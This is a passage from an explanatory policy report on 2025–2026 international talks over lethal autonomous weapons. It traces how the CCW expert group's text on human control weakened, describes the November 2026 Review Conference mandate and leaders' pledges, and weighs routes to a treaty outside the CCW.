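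If a weapon must have all five characteristics to meet the definition, nearly every system in use falls outside it. A Phalanx crew can switch off its gun, and Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn. Even the quadcopters reportedly tested near Bakhmut would fall outside it unless their software kept learning in flight. China could therefore support a ban based on this definition and still build drones that hunt for tanks or people. It abstained in the 2026 vote.

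The United Kingdom warmly welcomed the expert group's work and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did not call for a treaty at the September meeting. Ukraine abstained in the 2024 vote. It has reason to be cautious, because a treaty Russia did not join would restrict only one side of the war.

**The states that want a treaty** include Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which jointly proposed a new protocol. Austria argued that without common rules, each country will interpret the law differently. Most of these states favour a mix of bans and limits, much like the ICRC's proposal. Switzerland is open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

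### Human control in three drafts

The expert group's text became weaker between December 2025 and September 2026, and most of the known cuts to its safeguards came in the last week.

| Subject | December 2025 | July 2026 | Adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Human judgement and control | "Control and human judgment" |
| Chain of command | A person assesses legal duties, with regard for ethics | The same | Responsible human command; ethics removed |
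| Limits on use | Scale, types of target, time, area, number of engagements | The same | Appropriate limits on scale, types of target, time and area |
| Changes to the mission | None of significance without a person | Only a person can change targets or mission | No agreed limit on changes by the weapon |
| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or self-destruction | Deactivation or neutralisation | The same, where feasible |
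| Military objects only | Yes | Removed | Absent |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Effects must be foreseeable | Required explicitly | Explicit requirement removed |

The first column comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The July column follows the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), two commentaries by supporters of the draft. The September wording of the standard comes from the chair and the American delegate, as recorded in the UN transcript.

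The new word order matters because it could let a government argue that software may supply the control. In "human judgement and control", "human" can describe both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it describes only "judgment". Human Rights Watch had asked the group on 1 September to attach "human" to both words. The requirement for a human chain of command only partly solves this problem, because it settles who is responsible but not who controls the weapon.

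The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of parts of the text on the final day, including a requirement that people review AI-identified military targets before an attack. According to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the newspaper described a closed session with UN cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia each had about ten lawyers at work, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

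The newspaper relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. Austria supported part of the account in a public statement, complaining of deleted paragraphs and "fundamental changes" that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. The American delegate explained some of the gaps differently, saying the group had run out of time to agree on matters such as when states should review a modified weapon. Lack of time may explain the gap on modifications, but it doesn't explain the removal of wording that was already in the draft.

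Some of the deleted wording resembled the Pentagon's own directive, which the US government was then rewriting. Both countries may have worried that even a non-binding text would influence how courts and allies read existing law.

The group agreed on a definition after years of trying. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the specific target and the timing. Terminal guidance therefore seems to fall outside it, as it does under the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

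EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) finds the definition's limits less clear. Earlier drafts covered only parts that were "functionally integrated" with the weapon, which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final version covers parts "operating together". In a network where different sensors and programs take turns finding and checking targets, it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. Targeting software like Maven could conceivably count as a part if it passed targets directly to a weapon.

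The ICRC objected mainly that the text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to restore the rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, and gave the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Castellanos-Jankiewicz found a gap in accountability when jamming cuts off a drone. Only what people did before launch can then count as human control, and they never saw the target. He also objected that the text assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the software. Existing law narrows the gap left by jamming, because a commander's duties already apply before launch.

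### The Review Conference of November 2026

The mandate expired in 2026, so the parties had to decide on the next step at their Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. There were three main proposals.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Formal meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
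| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on the subject | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Outcome | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday 16 November, and the states never adopted one. By the middle of the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal, and the campaigners' own count appeared under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would make up 77% of its members, more than enough under majority voting.

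Løvold (2026) follows the text through the rest of the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for an organisation that favours a treaty, but the final document matches his account of the result. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol".

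On Friday afternoon a compromise proposal called for a "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then gave way in stages. The proposal became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions (presumably still a protocol), and then an instrument with binding and non-binding "elements".

At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, the text had "elaborate" in place of "negotiate" and no longer included "prohibitions and restrictions".

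Under the new mandate, the group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027. It will specify how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument, which could be a binding protocol. The group has to adopt that report by consensus too.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called it "an empty agreement".

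The Swiss have a point, because the group must now write an instrument and not just a list of elements for one, but the critics are closer to the truth about what the group can achieve. The loss of "negotiate" probably matters less than the headlines suggested, since the United States and Russia could have vetoed a treaty at the end of formal negotiations anyway. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" is worse, because it lets the two countries argue in 2027 that the group's job is to explain existing law and that proposals for new bans lie outside it.

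### Promises by presidents and prime ministers

Two statements from the same month gave more support to human control, but neither created an obligation. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI in general "always under human control".

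By contrast, in November 2024 the US and Chinese governments both confirmed in writing that Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newer formula is also looser, because a human need only be "involved". That covers an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a name from Lavender, and a commander who launches a drone that then picks its own target.

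On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The proposal concerns AI in general, and it is unclear whether it would cover weapons. The G20 also works by consensus, and its members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Turkey, so Britain would face many of the same objections there as in Geneva.

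### Routes outside the CCW

States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states have done before. Many governments thought the CCW's 1996 rules on landmines were too weak, and a group of them wrote a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines the next year. Another group banned cluster munitions in 2008 while talks in the CCW were making no progress.

The General Assembly offers a second route to a treaty. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty. The treaty's supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it a week later by 154 votes to 3. The Assembly could also open negotiations on autonomous weapons itself. It held informal consultations on them in New York in May 2025.

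Panama suggested exploring a third possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which allows a majority of the parties to call a special conference on a new protocol. No single state could then veto the start of talks, but one could probably still veto the result, because the parties would expect to adopt a protocol by consensus.

Opponents reply that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only countries that weren't the problem. Japan, for example, has argued for rules that include the states with the most advanced technology, and its neighbours China, Russia and North Korea did not vote for the 2026 resolution. Supporters hope a treaty would also influence countries that don't join. The United States never joined the mine treaty, but it has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991.

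Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland left the same treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to defend themselves. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, especially if Russia stayed outside it and kept using drones that choose their own targets. Limits on a weapon's targets, search area and search time would probably survive better than a complete ban, since an army could keep its defences against missiles and drones without leaving the treaty.
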